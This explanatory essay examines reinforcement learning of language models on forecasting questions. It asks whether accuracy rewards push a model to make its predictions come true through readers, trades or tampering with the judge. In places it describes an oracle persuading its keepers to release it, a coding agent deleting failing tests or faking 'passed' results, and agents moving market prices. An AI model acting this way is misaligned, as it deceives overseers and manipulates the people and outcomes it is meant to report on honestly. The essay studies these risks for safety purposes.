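# Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions and the incentive to make predictions come true

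## Why might a system rewarded for correct answers try to change the world?

Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict events. The model receives a question, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate before June, and answers with a probability. When the question resolves, meaning that someone has recorded what happened, a program computes a reward by comparing the probability with the outcome. Training then adjusts the model to make forecasts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. Developers have used the method since 2025, partly because the correct answers become known with time and nobody has to grade forecasts by hand.

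Older writing on AI safety warns about rewards of this kind in its discussion of oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The idea appealed to people who feared that a very capable autonomous system would pursue the wrong goals. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds a political argument for oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous system, because each would put in its own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

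People still read the answers and act on them, though. Armstrong considered limiting an oracle's output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He concluded that this would slow any attempt by the oracle to talk its keepers into releasing it, but that it could still steer people through the content of its answers. He also warned that an oracle trained by reward would learn that certain responses make a reward more likely, and would come to model in detail the people who give the rewards.

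If nobody hands out the reward and it depends on accuracy alone, a forecaster can earn it in two ways. It can work out what will happen and report that, or it can make a prediction that comes true because it was published. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give the example of an oracle that predicts a stock will rise, which leads investors who trust the oracle to bid up the price. In the worst cases, where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely, they write that the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more broadly that an oracle judged on predictive accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that its attempts to do so can be dangerous even if the prediction does not come exactly true.

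Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward. They chose this assumption reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. They proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded only when nobody has seen its answer. They showed which answers such an agent would prefer, but whether training a language model produces anything like that agent depends on how the training works.

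### Rewards from automatic checks

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different attempts. Each attempt, including the reasoning, any searches and the final answer, is called a rollout. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score. Training then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable. The model learns only from the scores of its own attempts, without being shown a correct line of reasoning.

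"Well rewarded" needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets one by sampling several rollouts for the same question and taking their average reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used GRPO to train a forecasting model. With *K* rollouts and *R* for the reward, they define the advantage of rollout *i* as

advantage*ᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − (*R*₁ + … + *R_K*) / *K*

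If a model attempts 17 × 24 four times and gets 408 twice, the two correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and the two wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The update makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, including the reasoning, even though the reward came only at the end. If all four attempts had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

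The reward in this example comes from an automatic check, and the approach had most of its early success in fields where such checks are easy to write. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Turtel and colleagues point out that relying on these checks restricts the approach to tasks that a program can grade during training, and they propose forecasting as a way past that limit.

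In the immediate checks, the model's answer also has no effect on what counts as correct. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, even if the model argues persuasively for 398. A submitted program does determine whether the tests pass, but a fixed test suite requires the same outputs for the same inputs whatever the model submits. Unless the model tampers with the checker, it can therefore raise its reward only by giving a better answer.

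A system rewarded for correct answers might tamper with the checker. A coding agent with access to the test files could delete the test that its program fails, or write "passed" into the results file, and be rewarded for a program that does not work. Such tampering produces a false record, which a better-protected checker would prevent. But if a forecast that a stock will rise causes the rise, the checker is correct to record that it happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke also separate the two problems, and add as a separate condition that nobody can manipulate the automated judge. Turtel and colleagues address the first problem by using a second language model as the judge, which reads later news to decide whether each event happened and never sees the forecasts. This is a good defence against a forecast worded to sway the judge, but not against one that influences the event itself.

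### How to score a probability

Trainers reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. If the reward were just 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a model that thought an event 51% likely and a model that thought it 99% likely would both do best by answering "yes". Their answers would no longer show the difference in probability, which is most of what makes a forecast useful.

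The Brier score is the standard example. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it expects to pay

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it expects to pay

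0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Timidity costs the same here, since a report of 0.5 also has an expected cost of 0.25. For any belief *q* and any report *r*, the expected cost works out as

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its belief. The second term comes from the event's uncertainty and remains even when the forecaster reports honestly.

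GRPO can use the negative Brier score as its reward. Suppose four rollouts on one question end in forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the advantage of each if the event happens, if it does not, and on average over many similar questions of which 70% turn out "yes".

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
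| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

A single outcome always gives the highest reward to the forecast nearest to it. If the event happens, the update pushes hardest towards the forecast of 0.9, even though 0.7 was the better estimate. The well-calibrated forecast scores best only on average over many questions, which is one reason this training is noisier than training on arithmetic problems.

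Turtel and colleagues train with another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This rule penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0.001 for an event that then happens receives a penalty of about 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1. Under either rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by honestly reporting its belief.

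*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes that last condition explicit, noting that earlier work on scoring rules assumes predictions do not influence the events they predict. In the formula above, this means that *q* stays fixed while *r* varies. A forecaster that cannot affect *q* can reduce only the first term. One that can affect *q* can also reduce the second term, which falls from 0.25 for a coin flip to zero for a certainty. If publishing a forecast of 0.9 itself raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and leaving the event alone.

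Switching from the Brier score to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove this advantage. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all such rules give a higher expected score when the underlying probabilities are more extreme. A rule that rewards knowledge has to give higher scores for events about which more can be known, and it gives the same score whether the event was already predictable or the forecaster made it so.

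### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the thing it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this with a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event after the forecaster announces *p*. The function is constant for tomorrow's rain, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but it varies with *p* for a bank run, because depositors who read that a run is likely may withdraw their money.

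Hudson gives less dramatic examples. Inflation forecasts affect what consumers do and so affect inflation, crime forecasts affect where the police go, and mortality forecasts affect how people use healthcare. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a prediction of burglaries sends patrols to a street, the burglars may stay away, and the prediction will look wrong because people believed it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers a market forecaster whose following is so large that their predictions might negate themselves in this way. An accuracy reward would discourage that forecaster from announcing a self-negating number, but it would still favour whichever other announcement made the market easiest to predict.

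Social scientists studied the problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and his best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic ones, asked whether a published forecast could be correct if the public reacts to it. They found that it could if the reaction varies smoothly enough with the forecast, because there is then some number that remains right after people have responded to it. Later writers call this number a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning in 2020, when they introduced the term "performative prediction". They were concerned more with the deployed model as a whole than with any single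 forecast. ICLR's *Performative Prediction made practical* illustrates the idea with a bank whose model decides who gets a loan. Rejected applicants learn what the model looks for, adjust their finances and apply again, and the model becomes less accurate because the applicants no longer resemble those in its training data.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether an honest forecaster could still be right when the public reacts to its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke, whom Hudson credits with first raising the issue for oracle AI, later asked instead what a forecaster would choose to announce if it gained only from being right. When any of several announcements would come true if made, accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that is good for the people listening.

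Training on forecasting questions makes this old problem more practical, though how much depends on whether the events have already happened. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes they train on as independent of the model, giving an election and a court decision as examples. This is correct for their data, because every event was over before training began and no forecast could change it. They leave training on events as they unfold to future work. In that setting, whether outcomes are independent of the model depends on who reads its forecasts and what they do next, and Simon thought independence might fail in elections. The question is therefore whether rewarding a language model for accuracy about real events also teaches it to make its forecasts come true, and whether the answer changes when the events are still open.

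## How are language models trained on forecasting questions?

Whether a forecast could influence the outcome it is scored on depends on whether the event is already over when the model answers, and on who can see the answer before the question resolves. These two facts divide training runs into four set-ups.

In *training on resolved questions*, the event is over before the model makes its forecast, and the developer hides the outcome and all later news from the model. In live training, the event is still open, so the developer stores the forecast and adds the reward once the outcome is known. *Live training with unread forecasts* keeps every forecast stored until its question resolves, so that no person or program able to affect the event sees it. In *live training with published forecasts*, other people see the forecast before then, for example on a website or in a report to a client. In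 *live training of an acting agent*, the model can also act to influence the event, for example by trading, sending messages or posting online. A model that only searches the web and then forecasts does not count as an acting agent here.

Nearly all published work uses resolved questions. A few teams have begun using unresolved ones, but none reports publishing its training forecasts before resolution or rewarding an agent that could trade or post.

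### Learning from events that are already over

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated questions from an archive of dated English-language news articles. For each example, they picked a date between July 2024 and January 2025 and had software use only articles published before that date to write a yes/no question about an event expected within days or weeks.

They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the separate judge to settle the outcomes and discarded any question it could not resolve with high confidence. This left 5,120 training questions.

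The forecasting model was Qwen3-32B, which is openly available and has 32 billion parameters. It received a question and the earlier articles, reasoned at length in text and finished with a probability between 0.001 and 0.999. It answered each question four times, and the logarithmic score turned each probability into a reward. For example, the four forecasts for an unlikely event might be 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the table gives the reward and advantage of each.

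| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Advantage if it happens | Reward if it does not | Advantage if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.91 | −1.73 | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.12 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | +0.58 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | +1.27 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

If the event happens, training discourages the forecast of 0.02 about nine times as strongly as it encourages that forecast when the event doesn't happen. Training therefore favors confident forecasts only if they are nearly always right. The team used 32 questions per update, so one pass through the data took 160 updates.

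They tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Before training, it had a Brier score of 0.2472, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. After training, it scored 0.1793. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger but did not have this training, scored 0.2111. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32B model improved its score only slightly, to 0.2390. Much of the improvement from training came from better calibration, meaning that the model's stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events occurred. The average gap between the two fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

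The model's original training text might have contained a few of the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues state that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which that text ends. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that Qwen3's developers never reported an official cutoff. When asked, the models most often named October 2023 or June 2024, but they were released only in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested their own model only on events from May 2025 onwards, while the test questions in *Future-as-Label* begin in February. The text probably did not contain many of the outcomes, because a model that remembered the answers would not have scored close to 0.25 before it was trained on forecasting questions.

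Turtel and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not evaluate "deployment-time feedback loops", which they say are "under active exploration". The phrase probably refers to live training, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own forecasts as they resolve. The improvement on past events therefore doesn't show what accuracy rewards would teach a model in live training.

### Overconfidence, guesswork and searching

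The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, published an earlier run in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. In a larger run, they added 100,000 questions generated by software from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and showed the model only headlines from before that date. They call the training "online" because the model was given each question once, in date order, and then its outcome. But the events were already in the past, so this is still training on resolved questions.

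One of their main difficulties was overconfidence, and it came from a detail of GRPO. The standard version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which gives every question an update of about the same size. This spoils a proper scoring rule. Take an event with a true probability of 0.9 and two rollouts, one answering 0.9 and the other 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 has the better Brier score by 0.01, and if it does not, the worse one by 0.19. An advantage is half of that difference when there are only two rollouts, so without the division the forecast of 1.0 has an average advantage of

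0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005

and training favours the honest 0.9. With the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. The average for the forecast of 1.0 becomes

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8

and training pushes the model towards certainty. In the experiments, the standard version put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, although some answers then drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence. The team added penalties for such text, which made both problems less severe. *Future-as-Label* and several later runs also leave the division out.

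The best model, combining seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 on 1,265 later Polymarket questions (95% confidence interval 0.178 to 0.203). OpenAI's o1, a leading general model of the time, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices were much more accurate, scoring 0.151.

Another weakness of yes/no questions as training material is that even a model that reasons badly answers about half of them correctly. Chandak and colleagues therefore used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. One language model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another discarded or rewrote most of them, leaving about 52,000. The forecasting model gives a short answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

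Chandak and colleagues first trained a model with a version of the Brier score. Under this reward, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p*² on average if the model reports *p* honestly. A 5% guess therefore earns 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence, and the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average to *p* + *p*², or 0.0525 for the same guess, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating that probability honestly.

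They also found that more than 40% of the questions that passed the first selection contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for answers in the questions. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, gives this finding more prominence. The team trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the filtered questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. It achieved a better Brier score on 302 held-out questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI.

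Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 already resolved questions about whether something would happen by a given date. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by Mantic's researchers for Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service they used, describes the method. Separate research agents gathered background for each question, and the trained model saw only their summary. The model then described several scenarios, each with its own probability distribution for when the event would occur, and a program calculated the final probability from the combined distribution. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without the research summaries or the distribution tools, the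 same training raised the score by only 3 points.

A model could gain more by learning to find background information itself, so *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) made searching part of the training. The model had up to ten turns per question, in which it could search the web, open pages, consult old versions of Wikipedia and request economic data. All 2,113 training questions came from Polymarket bets that had already resolved, so everything the model retrieved was filtered to keep it from finding the answers. One filter blocked prediction-market sites, another removed material dated after the cutoff, and a language model then checked each remaining result for hints about the outcome. The Brier reward depended on the final probability, but training also adjusted the searches that led to it.

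Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, but the model may also have searched less because searching often failed. In a rollout they print in full, the filters rejected both pages the model tried to open in its first four turns. The clearest gains were in calibration and in the share of questions the model answered, which rose from 79% to almost 100%.

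Afifi and colleagues also report that their trained model beat every leading model they tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. This lead means little, because they had only 265 questions, and in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, a difference of 0.011 over 1,265 questions was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. The team had deliberately chosen hard questions, keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%.

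It is also risky to compare scores between papers because their questions differ in difficulty. In one Metaculus tournament that Thinking Machines mentions, 18.8% of the comparable questions resolved "yes". On a set with that share, answering 18.8% every time would require no ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, yet it would score 0.188 × 0.812 = 0.153, better than the 0.179 in *Future-as-Label*.

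### Why wait for events that are still open?

One reason to prefer live questions is that they don't need filters to hide the outcome. The event has not happened yet, so the model can use the ordinary web. Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcome, which can leak in many ways. Chandak and colleagues avoided online search engines altogether because publishers revise articles after their printed date and search rankings can reflect later events. The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. If a question about whether something will happen before 2030 has already resolved in 2026, the answer is probably "yes".

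The other reason is that usable questions are in limited supply. A past event is useful only if the model does not already know the outcome, so it must fall between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. When a newer model has a later cutoff, some of these events are no longer useful for training it. Chandak and colleagues make this point about fixed datasets, and so consider the method of generating questions more lasting than the dataset. Training repeatedly on the same questions does not help much either. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues found that this led to severe overfitting, as the model in effect learned the outcomes.

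Language models can learn a good deal about forecasting without training on live questions. Amit Levy built a set of tools that imitthe web as it stood on a past date, using old Wikipedia revisions, archived pages and search data cut off at that date. Levy described the work in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, posted online under the name ivy0. A model trained this way on resolved questions entered live Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, so at least some of the skill carried over to current questions. It performed better with simple live tools than with the imitations it had trained on, which suggests that the imitations left out useful information.

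### A daily training loop

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on open questions. Each day their software visits 72 websites and turns what it finds into yes/no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. This typically leaves about 2,000 questions, and the system selects 500 that cover a range of subjects.

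At 20:00 the model receives the batch. It makes four attempts at each question and has to search the web at least once before answering. The system stores each attempt with its searches, their results and the final probability. The attempts receive no reward until 20:30 the next day, when a program looks up the outcomes, computes the negative Brier score of each stored forecast as its reward, and updates the model with GRPO. The update trains the model on the text it wrote, including its search queries, but not on the text of the search results.

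Over five days of observation, the program could not retrieve an outcome for 35.65% of questions on average, because a website published late or the event was postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues dropped these questions from training. If that rate held throughout, they trained on about 320 questions a day and about 2,600 in total.

Han and colleagues ran the loop for eight days with three small models, of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested each original model and its eight daily checkpoints on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from one checkpoint to the next. The paper plots these gains with 95% bootstrap intervals, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, but doesn't give the Brier scores as numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because all 500 questions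 came from one evaluation day and the outcomes of same-day questions can share a cause, such as a heatwave that raises temperatures in a dozen cities.

A separate daily test, with at most 50 questions of several kinds, ran for five days. All three models did better after training than before, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search, a much stronger general model. But scores varied widely from day to day. GPT-5.4 with web search scored 47.43 on the test's 100-point scale on 3 May 2026 and 21.72 two days later, so a lead on a single day is weak evidence.

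The experiment shows that rewards arriving a day late can improve a forecaster. It does not show that live questions are better training material than resolved ones, because it included no comparison with the same models trained for as long on past events.

Han and colleagues do not say who could read the stored forecasts before the outcomes arrived. Their description is consistent with nobody having read them, in which case FutureWorld is live training with unread forecasts. The search queries, however, went to a commercial search service outside the laboratory.

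### What delay and noise cost

Training on live events favours questions that resolve soon. FutureWorld uses questions about the next day so that it can update the model the next day. This excludes questions about, for example, next year's election. A reward that arrived after six months would also apply to rollouts from a model that had since changed many times, and GRPO works best on rollouts from the current model or a very recent one. Chandak and colleagues rejected live training because waiting for events was too slow. At about 320 usable questions a day, FutureWorld would need more than five months to collect as many questions as Chandak and colleagues generated from old news. If it kept all of its roughly 2,000 daily candidates, it would need about forty days.

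Noise also affects training on resolved questions, but it is a bigger problem when each day brings only a few hundred outcomes. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores better on average than a forecast of 0.9, but it takes about 84 independent questions of this kind for the difference in Brier score to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. Telling a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.75 takes about 1,300 questions.

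Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much random outcomes affect learning. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One version rewarded the model for giving the right number. In the other, a simulated coin flip with that probability replaced the number with 100 or 0, and the model had to learn from the results. Of two runs of this noisy version, one learned almost as well as the version without noise, and the other ended up closer to a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

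Levy responded by training on 512 open Polymarket questions with the current market price as the target, which is far less noisy than a single outcome. The price came with the question, so the model's forecast could not change the target, as with resolved questions, even though the events were still open. However, the model was rewarded only for getting closer to the market's price, and ivy0 later reported that such training generalised poorly to questions that had attracted less discussion online. Levy guesses that the model learned to find a forecast online instead of making one.

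FutureWorld has a milder version of this problem, because its model can look up betting odds during a search. Afifi and colleagues found that when models could see the market price, every model moved its forecasts close to that price and none reliably beat it. Han and colleagues say it is an open problem how market odds affect what their model learns.

### Live questions with other kinds of training

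Two other approaches use fresh questions without clearly training on live outcomes. According to Han and colleagues, the company UniPat AI runs a daily live loop but rewards its model for meeting written criteria for good reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also describes this kind of reward. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoForesight, which reads news from 125 websites each day and writes questions that resolve the next day. One group of agents gathers and saves evidence. A second group forecasts from the saved evidence alone, and reinforcement learning trains only the second group.

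Saving the evidence allows new forecasts to be sampled after the outcome is known. If EvoForesight trains on those forecasts, it is training on resolved questions, however recent they are. If it trains on the forecasts made the day before, the training is live. The final accuracy doesn't show which forecasts were used, but only the earlier ones existed in time to influence the outcome.

| Run | Training questions | Does the model search during training? | Set-up |
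|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket, with 100,000 generated ones in a larger run | No | Resolved questions |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | No | Resolved questions |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 from news | No | Resolved questions |
| Mantic with Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | No | Resolved questions |
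| ivy0 | Several sets, including Metaculus questions | Yes, on an imitation of the past web | Resolved questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Yes, through filters | Resolved questions |
| Han and colleagues | Up to 500 a day for eight days | Yes, on the live web | Live, with unread forecasts if nobody saw the stored ones |
| Chen and colleagues | New questions every day | No, separate agents search | Live or resolved, depending on when it samples the training forecasts |

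### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasting systems have improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* warns, however, that tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

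In a stricter comparison, Metaculus has a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points. People still held the top four places in the individual ranking. Skill at such questions does not guarantee skill at conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was still behind the best people at conditional questions.

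These successes provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical system as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with models it had not trained for forecasting. The training runs described above mostly raised small or medium-sized models to the level of large general ones.

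It is harder to establish whether the large laboratories train their general models on forecasting outcomes. In their post for Thinking Machines, Mantic's researchers write that the off-the-shelf models had "to our knowledge" received no explicit training in forecasting. Levy, writing as ivy0, says such training is "clearly not happening yet", because general models had improved less at forecasting in two years than a few thousand dollars of dedicated training could achieve. Levy infers this from performance, and neither post cites a statement from a laboratory. Levy's thesis also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the details of their reinforcement learning private.

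Outside training, people already act on AI forecasts. Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers use the company's forecasts in trading decisions. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, bets on its own system's forecasts in a prediction market. If either company rewarded its model based on how those forecasts turned out, it would be training the model live on forecasts that people had acted on before the outcome was known.

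## How could a forecast, or a forecasting agent, change the outcome?

When a customer trades on an AI forecast, the trade usually moves a price without changing the event. A forecast can improve its own score only by changing the event or the record a program uses to compute the reward. It could do so through the people who read it, trades, other forecasts, the judge that settles the question, or an agent's own tools. Most of the evidence about the size of these effects comes from human forecasters and traders.

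### Readers who act on the forecast

Election forecasts can change the outcome because the people who read them can also vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain about the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. The 2019 version of the paper adds that coverage of such forecasts tends to affect the leading candidate more. A forecast of a comfortable win can therefore make that win less likely, as supporters decide that their votes are not needed.

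The 2019 version also looks at survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. Democrats and independents were unusually confident that the result would be decisive, and people who were confident of this were less likely to report having voted. This is only a correlation, and people who think an election is settled may differ from other voters in other ways.

In a field experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed voters different polls and asked them, before and after, how close they expected the race to be (*One in a Million*, 2017). The polls changed voters' expectations but not whether they voted. A poll showing a four-point lead is less dramatic than a forecast giving the same candidate an 85% chance, so this result doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one. Still, the effect of a forecast on turnout in a real election is probably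 small and may be zero.

A forecast could have more effect when its readers are few and powerful. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical case in which several AI companies consult the same forecasting system about whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, concludes that it would gain nothing by slowing down alone, and speeds up too. The forecast proves accurate, mainly because the companies read it. This requires only a handful of executives to change their minds, whereas a forecast that swings an election has to influence thousands of voters.

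### Trading on the forecast

An agent that trades can act on its forecast without showing it to anyone. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices and a list of its holdings. It could search the web and make notes before deciding what to buy or sell. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting capital. The experiment tested the models without training them, although each prompt summarized the model's recent wins and losses.

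Zhang and colleagues write that the agents could not materially influence market prices because their positions were small relative to the money in the markets. This is plausible for the busiest markets but less so for quiet ones. Each model could put up to 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. For comparison, *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested forecasters on 150 Kalshi markets with a median total trading volume of $35,000. A $1,500 stake is about 4% of such a market's total volume, and if all six models had taken the same side, their $9,000 would have been about a quarter. The smallest market had a total volume of $5,600.

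Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' orders often failed because nobody was selling the contract at the price the models bid. A buyer can then give up or offer more, and offering more raises the price. Stakes of this size could probably move prices in a market with little trading, at least for a while.

However, moving the price would not have changed most of the outcomes, because 71% to 97% of settled positions, depending on the model, were bets on the weather.

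In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their system, Raven-Agent, trade much smaller stakes on a live Polymarket account. It made 20 predictions and earned a profit of $53.92. It held $251.01 in seven open positions, about $36 each, and its program reduced any bet that was too large for the market. Positions this small seem unlikely to have a lasting effect on a price, let alone on an event.

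Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a trading agent on live markets at scale, because each exploratory bet costs real money and takes days to settle. This may be one reason no one has published an example of training an acting agent live. If someone rewarded an agent for its trading profits, the agent would have a direct financial interest in the outcome. Suppose it spends $1,500 on contracts priced at 20 cents. It then owns 7,500 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens, so every percentage point it adds to the event's probability is worth $75 to it.

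Some human traders already appear to exploit such an interest. Polymarket runs a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes, settled using an average of prices on the major exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after this contract was introduced, Bitcoin trading spiked at the moment of settlement and the price then often swung back. The paper's explanation is that people who had bet on a rise bought Bitcoin in the final seconds to push the price up, and people who had bet on a fall sold it to push the price down. According to the crypto news site Unchained, a small group of traders may have made $8.2 million this way. Singapore Management University, where Yu works, gives a lower figure, saying that about $1.28 million moved from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders.

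The pattern was largely absent from the fifteen-minute version of the contract. The agents in Prediction Arena could not have used the trick, because they had no way to buy or sell Bitcoin itself.

### When a market price is the label

In the cases so far, the reward would depend on what happened. Some trainers instead use a market price as the target, and a price is usually much easier to change than an event. Levy recorded the prices in advance. But suppose a trainer wants to use questions about an election in 2028 without waiting for the result, and rewards the model for predicting the market price a month later. An agent that can trade, or whose forecasts traders read, could then change the price it is rewarded for predicting.

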